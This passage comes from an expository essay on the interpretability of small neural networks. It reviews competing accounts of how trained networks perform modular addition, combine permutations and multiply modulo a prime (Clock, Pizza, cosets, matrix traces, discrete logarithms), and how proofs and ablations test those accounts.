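This happens when the two inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. But 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, so a network that uses only the midpoint cannot distinguish the two sums. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The Pizza network's three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For the inputs 40 and 14, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third, so the other two circles have to compensate for the first.

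Zhong and colleagues checked this by keeping only one circle in the embedding table. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the formula predicts. The Clock network's errors did not depend on $a-b$.

### The tests that separated the two

The team also turned these differences into metrics that a program could compute for any network. Gradient symmetry compares how a logit responds to separate small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The responses should match if the network averages the embeddings, since averaging treats them alike, but generally not if it multiplies them, since the effect of changing one factor then depends on the other.

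Distance irrelevance uses only the logit of the right answer. It is how much this logit varies among input pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by how much it varies over all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as it should in a Pizza.

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
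| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Finally, they isolated the Pizza network's main circles one at a time and compared the logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

That 75% is weaker evidence against the Clock than it seems, because the two formulas overlap. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) generated artificial logits from the exact Pizza formula and found that the Clock's waves explained 81% of their variance. The same figure can be derived by hand. The formulas differ only by the factor $|\cos|$, which has an average of $2/\pi$ and an average square of $1/2$, so they share $(2/\pi)^2/(1/2) = 8/\pi^2 \approx 0.81$ of their variance. Someone who tried only the Clock formula on a Pizza network would have found a fairly good fit and might not have tried the Pizza formula.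 Nanda and colleagues reported 64–74% for four of their networks, for example, and we cannot tell from that figure which of the two those networks used.

The gradient test has a different weakness. With fixed attention, the MLP receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, whatever the network learns. Symmetric gradients therefore follow almost entirely from the architecture and are weak evidence of which algorithm the network learned. Networks with ordinary attention are more informative because they could learn either algorithm. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a wide one that counted as a Pizza on both measures, with a gradient symmetry of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. In a network with ordinary attention, they also saw a Pizza-like pattern that appeared early in training and then faded.

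They then trained many networks with a blend of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the learned algorithm changed from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn Clock. A few networks fell in between, perhaps because they used Pizza for some circles and Clock for others.

But the main comparison between the Clock and Pizza explanations left out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues kept only those with clean circles in their embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and the team left those networks' algorithms for future work. Some of these networks may have used circles too, since principal component analysis can blend two circles of similar size into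 shapes that look like neither.

### How the MLP doubles an angle

Nanda's and Zhong's teams knew what went into the MLP and what came out, largely because they could run the network on every possible input. They did not explain how a few hundred ReLU neurons turn half the angle of the sum into the whole angle. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this for transformers with fixed attention.

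Each neuron in their main network mostly used one frequency, and its wave had an offset, or phase, $\phi$. The weights from the neuron to the logits formed a wave with almost exactly twice that phase. Leaving out the factor that depends on $a-b$, the neuron therefore adds $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2+\phi)]\cos(wc+2\phi)$ to the logit of $c$. The phases of the neurons were spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all phases:

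$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This follows from shifting the phase to $\theta = \phi + w(a+b)/2$. The ReLU term becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)$, which no longer involves the inputs, and the other term becomes $\cos(2\theta - w(a+b-c))$. Only the combination $a+b-c$ is left, and the remaining integral over $\theta$ is the constant $2/3$. The MLP estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.

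The main network used four frequencies, and its sums differed from the exact integrals by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also proved limits on the error from the weights alone. They reasoned that a person who really understands the MLP should be able to guarantee what it does without testing every case. The limits they proved were 48–70%, which is below the 100% that would make the explanation empty but more than ten times the real error. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand why the rectangles work as well as they do.

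The explanation also held in many other networks, though not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's main frequency was the same on its input and output sides. The error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies those 100 networks used.

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, and the Clock formula did better than the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. This was puzzling because the network had fixed attention and so had to start by averaging.

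They traced the difference to a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most neurons. It adds a term proportional to $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits. When the inputs are almost opposite each other, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to −1, so the term adds most to the correct answer's logit where the Pizza is weakest. The Pizza's own factor multiplying $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ runs from 0 to 1. If the network gives the second term a weight of 0.42, for example, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72, so the result looks much like a Clock.

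Zhong and colleagues had found the same term in their Pizza network and called it an "accompanying pizza". They thought it unimportant because removing it lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. That was a reasonable conclusion about accuracy, but a term can change the scores a lot while rarely changing which answer scores highest. They also got their 99% fit for the Pizza formula by isolating one circle, which removes the second wave. The two teams' results are therefore compatible. A network can average its inputs like a Pizza and score its answers like a Clock, so which one it resembles depends on which of these steps a researcher examines.

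### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They named it after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about splitting one remainder problem into several smaller ones.

For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and each number from 0 to 90 has a different pair of remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Only 10 has the remainders 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that has both resulting remainders. This works whenever the modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor greater than 1.

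With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so a neuron that follows it responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder when divided by 6, such as 0, 6 and 12. These numbers form a set called a coset. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the same frequency repeats every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron's responses to 0 and 6 are almost identical, and its responses to 0 and 12 are slightly less similar.

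McCracken and colleagues call such a set of near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. For a prime modulus $n$ and frequency $f$, they find the step size $d$ for which $f \times d$ leaves a remainder of 1. Moving $d$ places along the numbers then shifts the wave by only $1/n$ of a cycle. The approximate coset around $c$ contains the numbers within a few such steps on either side:

$$\{c-k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}$$

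Yip's main network used a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 12, so the step is 5, because 12 × 5 = 60. The approximate coset that extends three steps either side of 0 is 44, 49, 54, 0, 5, 10 and 15. A wave that peaks at 0 is above 0.94 at all seven.

In their account, each neuron narrows the answer down to an approximate coset. Neurons of different frequencies narrow it down in different ways, until only one candidate fits them all. To support this, they trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under a wide range of settings. In the first layer, the total input to nearly every neuron was close to a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency. They call a neuron with this kind of input a simple neuron. In MLPs, they could replace the neurons in every layer with sums of such waves and keep perfect accuracy. The later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$.

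Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the neurons' outputs, while McCracken and colleagues fitted sums of two waves to the neurons' inputs before ReLU. Both descriptions can be right, even though they seem contradictory, because applying ReLU to a sum of two waves produces products of waves.

They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks $m$ frequencies at random and weights them equally, so that the right answer scores $m$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

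$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For a modulus of 59, a margin $\delta$ of 0.1 and a probability of 0.95, this gives

$$m>\frac{8.155+4.605}{3.447-1}\approx 5.2$$

Six random frequencies are therefore enough for the right answer to lead by at least 0.6 out of 6. The number needed grows very slowly with the modulus, so a modulus of one million needs only 14 for the same margin and probability. Networks can use fewer because the bound covers random choices and is not tight. Most of Yip's networks used three to five.

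In experiments across many moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In the theory of Morwani and colleagues, a network uses every frequency, whereas transformers use a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no embedding table also used every frequency. Adding either an embedding table or a second hidden layer cut the number sharply, though they don't know why.

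### What the textbook name adds

The theorem works by splitting the modulus into smaller factors, but 59 is prime, so it is unclear how much of the theorem applies.

McCracken and colleagues say they first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors, and early results with such moduli seemed to confirm this. Then they noticed that networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't. One such frequency isn't enough to determine the answer. With a modulus of 66, for example, a frequency of 11 gives only the answer's remainder on division by 6, which leaves 11 candidates. The neurons with dividing frequencies also looked no different from the rest, so the team loosened the definition of a coset to cover both kinds of neuron.

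According to the paper's appendix, any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets. Once we know that the neurons follow sine waves, we are guaranteed to find approximate cosets, so finding them adds no further evidence that the network is doing something like the textbook procedure.

The logarithmic count is also weaker support than it looks. It arises because several random waves are unlikely to favour the same wrong answer, whatever the factors of the modulus. The actual Chinese remainder theorem would split 66 into 2, 3 and 11, but it could not split 59, which is prime, or 64, whose factors are all powers of two. If the networks depended on the theorem, the number of frequencies should vary irregularly with the factors of the modulus. Instead, it rose smoothly with the size of the modulus, for both primes and composites.

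One result does favour the name "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem". With a modulus of 66, every architecture tested learned frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than it learned other frequencies, which the wave account alone does not obviously explain. The idea also connects addition networks to permutation networks, where other researchers have reported exact cosets. But for a prime modulus, the name is best read as an analogy. The description is correct, but general enough to fit the Clock, the Pizza and probably any other solution built from waves.

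### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, several of the same researchers made a stronger claim about the Clock in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza, grouped the neurons by frequency, and recorded each neuron's total input for every pair of numbers.

If the attention heads had already added the angles, these inputs would lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. In the Pizza algorithm, they should fill a disc, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. They filled a disc in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance.

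The paper backs this up with a theorem about simple neurons. Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the angles of the two numbers. If a neuron's two waves have the same phase $\phi$, its input is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi)=(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ enter only through the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Together, the neurons that share the frequency therefore represent only a disc, however many there are. If the two phases are independent, the neurons together depend on all four of $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$, which place each pair of numbers on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. MLPs that receive the two embeddings side by side rather than added do form a torus.

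The theorem assumes that the neurons are simple and that the two phases follow the same continuous distribution. The paper notes that the Clock cannot occur under these assumptions and concludes that it does not arise naturally in practice. But the first assumption largely rules out the Clock by itself, because the Clock requires neurons that receive a wave in $a+b$, and such neurons are not simple. The case against the Clock therefore rests on measurements of real neurons, which strongly support it, with some exceptions. Across 703 networks of each type, the neurons in transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention responded most strongly to very similar input pairs. But the paper's appendix also reports that, with ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons carry an additional wave of the kind the Clock requires. It describes attention as a weak source of multiplication.

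The conflict with the 2023 measurements is only partly resolved. The team recomputed distance irrelevance and gradient symmetry on all combinations of inputs and candidate answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100 for gradient symmetry. The two types of transformer overlapped on both measurements, so neither can reliably classify a single network. But the groups still differed, with a statistical distance of 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetry, where zero means identical distributions. The team labels the gradient symmetry result a "very strong difference" in a table, which contradicts the appendix's conclusion that the two types are "very close to each other under all metrics".

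The findings may be compatible, because they concern different parts of the network. The disc describes the MLP's input, while distance irrelevance describes the final logits. Logits can look like a Clock's after an averaging step, as they did in Yip's network. Gradient symmetry depends on what would happen if an embedding moved slightly, to a point that represents no actual number. Ordinary attention could respond to such a move even if attention hardly changes the result for actual numbers.

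The researchers also disagree about what the Clock is. Nanda and colleagues described the attention heads and the MLP as sharing the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues emphasized attention, Yip and colleagues describe a Clock in which the MLP does the multiplying, and the December 2025 paper describes one in which the angle sum is complete before the MLP. The disc is good evidence against the December 2025 version, but much weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' version, in which the MLP still does part of the multiplication.

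The 2023 names have stayed in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, presents the Clock and the Pizza as distinct algorithms, though it also credits the 2025 work with unifying them. In November 2026, Sager and colleagues used distance irrelevance to check MLPs trained to add modulo 31, and got values between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock's waves also barely improved the fit. Those networks are clearly not Pizzas, but they may not be Clocks either. They received their two inputs side by side, and Zhong and colleagues had already found that such networks score very high on distance irrelevance while producing a pattern that differs from the Clock's.

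### What survived

In every account, neurons specialize in one main frequency, and the logits peak where the sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies $w$ does. The phase rule from Gromov's hand-built network, in which a neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, also holds in every account. Yip and colleagues found that the output phase is twice the input phase, which is the same rule for a neuron whose two input phases are equal.

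The shape of the waves has turned out to be less universal. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU MLPs without an embedding table to add modulo 97 and found that the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between a high value and a low one. The phase rule still held almost perfectly. Swaroop also built networks by hand to compare the shapes. With 64 ReLU neurons, square waves on the input side gave 44% accuracy and cosines gave 37%. With neurons that square their input, as in Gromov's construction, square waves gave 80% and cosines gave 96%. The best shape therefore depends on the type of neuron, which may explain the smooth cosines in some earlier work as much as the task does.

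The phase rule held even in networks that failed to learn addition. After training on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong, Swaroop's networks got only 0.4% of unseen sums right. When Swaroop replaced their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The failed networks' weights therefore contained nearly all the information the method needs. This does not show that the networks were adding by this method, because the replacement supplied clean waves and discarded everything else.

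The original claim that these networks add with trigonometry has therefore held up as a description of what they compute. It has held up less well as a description of their steps, which must also be the same for a learned circuit to match a human-designed algorithm. The evidence no longer supports a clean division into networks that multiply waves and networks that average points. The networks that researchers have examined most closely appear to start by computing something close to an average, then use ReLU neurons to recover the angle of the sum without carrying out the textbook multiplications one by one.

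A good fit to the outputs could not have settled how the networks work. In the standard network that Sager and colleagues trained, the Clock's waves explained only 57% of the variance in the logits, yet the fitted formula alone answered every unseen sum correctly.

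## Permutations and modular multiplication

Order matters when combining rearrangements, unlike when adding numbers around a clock face. Swapping the first two of three cards and then the last two gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. In 2023 and 2024, three teams reverse-engineered small networks trained to combine rearrangements. They used the same network design and the same branch of mathematics but described three different algorithms.

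Similarly, networks trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly to one team and orderly to others, depending on how the researchers arranged the numbers. In both cases, the mathematics that researchers brought to a network strongly influenced what they found in it.

### Groups, cosets and matrices

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The six ways of rearranging three cards form another, called $S_3$. For rearrangements, $ab$ means doing $b$ first and then $a$.

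A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. The two members of $S_3$ that leave the card in place 3 where it is (doing nothing, and swapping the other two cards) form a subgroup. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same rearrangement $g$ gives a coset. For this subgroup, if $g$ comes second, the coset contains all the rearrangements that send the card in place 3 to one particular place. If $g$ comes first, it contains all those that bring one particular card to place 3. Either way, the cosets divide the six rearrangements into three pairs.

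A matrix representation, written $\rho$, assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination. One representation of $S_3$ treats the three objects being rearranged as the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every rearrangement is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. A simpler representation assigns +1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Both are irreducible, meaning they cannot be broken down into smaller representations. For addition modulo 113, the irreducible representations are rotations by the angle $w_k a$, so choosing one means choosing a frequency.

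The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For these representations, the trace is largest for the group member that changes nothing. For the triangle, it is 2 for that member, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by a third of a turn.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine members of any group by multiplying their matrices. Their main network learned to combine members of $S_5$, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. It had a separate embedding table for each of its two inputs, a layer of 128 ReLU neurons and an output layer with 120 logits.

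In the proposed algorithm, the tables supply the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, the neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and the output layer gives each candidate $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, the two matrices cancel and the trace reaches its maximum. For modular addition, the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

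The idea seems to have come from the mathematics, before anyone examined the weights. The acknowledgements credit a conversation at a party with sparking the project and Sam Marks with the core of the algorithm. In the terms used earlier, this was a what-then-where search.

The evidence was substantial. The tables used only 17 of a possible 120 independent directions, one for the ±1 representation and 16 for the entries of a 4×4 representation. The traces from those two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The team also recovered the 4×4 matrices of $ab$ from the neurons' activations. Deleting the directions that held these matrices raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while deleting those for $a$ or $b$ alone had no effect.

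The evidence was weakest for the multiplication itself. In the neurons that used the 4×4 representation, the product accounted for 11.3% of the variance, while $a$ and $b$ separately accounted for 76.7%. The output layer can only take weighted sums, so any network that answers correctly must already hold information about $ab$ in its neurons. Deleting that information would damage the network whatever method it used to compute the product. Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence about what went into the neurons and what came out, but they inferred the step in between.

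### Sorting by cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup to train 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the group of rearrangements of six objects. They also saw neurons concentrating on single irreducible representations. When they plotted what one neuron received from its left input, the value was nearly constant within each coset of a 20-member subgroup.

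They then tested every neuron against every subgroup (156 for $S_5$ and 1,455 for $S_6$). Over 99% of the neurons fitted some subgroup at least loosely, and for most of those, almost no variation remained within the cosets (less than a millionth, by the team's measure). Picking the best of 156 subgroups would produce some fits by luck, but none that close.

Suppose a neuron tests whether $ab$ moves the card in place 5 to place 1. First $b$ moves that card to some place $j$, and then $a$ moves the card in some place $i$ to place 1. The card from place 5 reaches place 1 only if $i = j$. The neuron can check this by giving each place a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. Its left weights add the number for $i$ and its right weights subtract the number for $j$, so the total is zero exactly when the card reaches place 1.

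ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed to detect those cases. When either neuron is active, the card from place 5 is not in place 1, and the output weights give higher scores to the candidates that put it elsewhere. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identify the rearrangement without any step that multiplies matrices.

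Stander and colleagues then reexamined each piece of evidence for matrix multiplication. They agreed that the weights concentrate on a few representations, but attributed this to the cosets, because a pattern that is constant on a subgroup's cosets can contain only certain representations. Their own ablations showed that the networks relied on the coset neurons, since removing the neurons that had not specialized in any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks. Apart from the ±1 representation, they found no matrices stored in the tables and no sign that the neurons multiplied any.

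They also offered an explanation for the logits. A coset network in effect counts the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share, and that count correlates with the trace. In the simplest case, the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place always equals the trace of the 4×4 matrix for $abc^{-1}$, plus one. A network that counted matching cards would therefore have the same logits as one that multiplied 4×4 matrices, apart from a constant that never changes the answer.

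Some findings favoured the coset account more directly. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The correlation was −0.2% for neurons whose subgroups were only related, though these neurons often shared a representation. The same subgroup also appeared with different representations in different training runs. Under the matrix account, these are different circuits, although they behave identically.

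### A prediction that other algorithms share

Under the coset account, each neuron has to distinguish zero from every other value, but ReLU discards negative totals. The account therefore predicts that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should lower the loss. When Stander and colleagues made this change, the loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. They called this "a very strange property" that the matrix algorithm does not predict.

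Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so these networks cannot use exact cosets, although McCracken and colleagues later described approximate cosets.

| Change to the network | Loss, $S_5$ (Stander) | Loss, addition modulo 53 (Wu) |
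|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0711 |
| Swap the left and right tables | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left input only | 22.39 | 17.2 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0663 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 0.029 | 1.79 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 0.0021 | 0.780 |

Every important effect appeared in both columns. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute-value result with the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = (x + |x|)/2$. The $x/2$ parts cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, leaving only $|x|/2$. Replacing ReLU with $|x|$ therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right.

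The size of the drop is about right too. Doubling the logits of a network with a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ would reduce the loss to between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how the wrong answers share the remaining probability, and the reported value is in that range. The prediction came true, but this is weak evidence for cosets because networks without them behave the same way.

### The structure both teams missed

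The matrices of $S_3$ permute the corners of the triangle. Similarly, the matrices of $S_4$ can permute the corners of a tetrahedron, and those of $S_5$ can permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these in the weights of trained networks.

Call the points $u_1$ to $u_5$, and let $d$ be a fixed direction in the same space. In the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, there is a neuron for every pair of points $i$ and $j$, with

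$$\text{input} = d\cdot\rho(a)^{-1}u_i - d\cdot\rho(b)u_j, \qquad \text{output weight for } c = -u_i\cdot\rho(c)u_j$$

The first input term is the height, along the direction $d$, of the point that $a$ moves to $u_i$, and the second is the height of the point to which $b$ moves $u_j$. If the two points are the same, the input is zero and $ab$ moves $u_j$ to $u_i$. This is the test in the coset account, and the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are now the heights of the five points. The output weight is −1 if $c$ moves $u_j$ to $u_i$, and +1/4 otherwise.

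The coset account left the numbers and the output weights mostly unspecified. In the networks that fit the new account, all the neurons for a given representation use the same direction $d$, and they cover every pair of points equally. This makes the whole circuit symmetric, so the score of a candidate $c$ depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity permutation exactly when $c$ is the right answer.

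A three-card example shows how close this comes to the matrix algorithm. Suppose the three corners have heights 1, 0 and −1, and both inputs leave the cards in place, so the correct output does too.

| Candidate | Score from the circuit | Score from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (correct) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Move every card one place (either way) | −1 | −1 |

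The trace formula explains 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores, even though the circuit never computes a product matrix. The percentage varies with the group and the heights, but logits can fit traces well without matrix multiplication.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the new form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Both earlier teams had therefore described real features of the neurons, but neither had given a correct, complete description of how the neurons work together.

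The new account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Over 50 training runs, their networks learned one 4×4 representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs a set of only five points, and so 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten points and 100 neurons. Across all the representations of $S_5$, the order from most to least often learned follows the size of the smallest set of points each one needs, not the size of its matrices.

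Wu and colleagues began with the representations that Chughtai and colleagues had identified, guessed one relation between the weights by analogy with Yip's work on modular addition, and predicted, before checking, that the points would form a set of this kind. Like the two teams before them, they favoured a particular piece of mathematics, so they needed a test that could show they were wrong.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

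Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Like Yip's error limits for addition networks, the test requires a proof about a network's behavior that takes less computation than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it measures an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

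For $S_5$, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a label for each neuron giving its representation and points. The program uses the labels to build an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly. By symmetry, the right answer in the idealised network has the same lead over the wrong ones for every input, so one run is enough to find that lead. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. On any input where the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

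The bound holds even if the labels are wrong, because wrong labels produce an idealised network far from the real one and so give a low bound. This makes the test much stricter than most measures of fit.

The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 input pairs. For about half the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many did not fit their account. In some, the direction $d$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of points had no neuron. These failures revealed gaps in their understanding that the earlier kinds of evidence had not, since all 100 networks used single representations and were constant on cosets.

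A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account also gave no useful bound, because it left out how ReLU neurons would do the multiplication.

For the 45 networks, the test shows that the formulas describe the weights closely enough to determine nearly all the answers. Because the networks have only one hidden layer, this comes close to establishing the steps of the computation. It doesn't rule out other descriptions that would do as well, or show that "comparing heights" is a better name for the process than "checking cosets". A program could also use some regularity in the weights that speeds up the proof without giving much insight.

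A bound of 0% is much less informative. The program has to assume that all the small deviations from the idealised network combine in the worst possible way, which Gross and colleagues identified as a key obstacle to the method. Wu and colleagues also had to decide how to turn the informal coset account into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Advocates of cosets might have written a better program. The result shows that the coset account was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the account was false.

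### Multiplication as disguised addition

People used to multiply large numbers by looking up their logarithms, adding them, and converting the sum back. The same method works for multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. The exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
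|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm (base 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7, we add their logarithms to get 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which matches the direct calculation, since 4 × 5 = 20 and 20 is 6 modulo 7. Multiplication modulo 7 is therefore addition modulo 6 with the numbers renamed, and multiplication modulo 113 is likewise addition modulo 112.

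In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues looked for sine and cosine waves in transformers trained to multiply modulo 97. Networks trained on addition use a few frequencies, but these networks used all frequencies about equally, with stronger cosines than sines. They concluded that multiplication requires a very different embedding from addition.

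The renaming could produce that result by itself. The simplest wave over the logarithms modulo 7 is +1 for even logarithms and −1 for odd ones. It alternates in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, but becomes +, +, −, +, −, − in the order 1 to 6. Building that second pattern from ordinary waves that repeat every seven numbers takes equal amounts of all three available frequencies. Number theorists have long known that the same is true for any prime and any frequency, as long as the sine and cosine over the logarithms are equally strong. A network that used just a few waves in logarithm order would therefore seem to use every ordinary frequency.

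In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Huu Danh Nguyen ordered the numbers by discrete logarithm before looking for waves in a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. In that order, four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56) stood out in the embedding table, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency. No neurons did in the ordinary order. Follow-up experiments with ten primes gave four to seven frequencies, and about 80% of the random seeds tried for 113 showed the pattern.

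Nguyen's claim that earlier researchers missed this because they used only ordinary waves is true of Furuta and colleagues, but others had already reordered the numbers. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) wrote down weights that multiply using discrete logarithms, then found similar waves in a trained network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) reported that the same reordering revealed regular stripes in networks trained to multiply modulo 61. They also found the stripes in kernel machines, which are not neural networks and were trained without gradient descent.

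### Whether reordering reveals order or creates it

Any 112 numbers can be reordered so that they rise and fall smoothly, so an analyst who could choose a new order for each neuron would find waves in all of them.

The analyst has much less freedom here. The task determines the logarithm order, and the same order applies to both inputs and all 512 neurons. The analyst can choose only the base, the number whose powers define the logarithm. There are 48 possible bases for 113, but switching between them only renames the frequencies and cannot reduce how many there are.

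We could also have expected this result before looking at any weights, because the numbers are only arbitrary symbols to the network, and training cannot depend on whether one is called 5 or 83. Leaving out zero, multiplication modulo 113 is the same task as addition modulo 112 with the numbers relabeled, so we should expect a network to learn the same mechanism for both. It would have been much more surprising if the waves had been missing. It is a bit misleading to say the network discovered logarithms, because only the analyst needs them, to convert between the two sets of labels.

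A transfer experiment by Furuta and colleagues gives some evidence that does not depend on a choice of waves. They froze the middle of a trained addition network and trained only new input and output tables, and the network learned multiplication. The frozen middle of a multiplication network also sped up learning addition. Frozen embedding tables did not transfer, as one would expect if the algorithms were the same and the names were different. But the frozen middle of a subtraction network failed to relearn even subtraction, so this kind of test is not very reliable.

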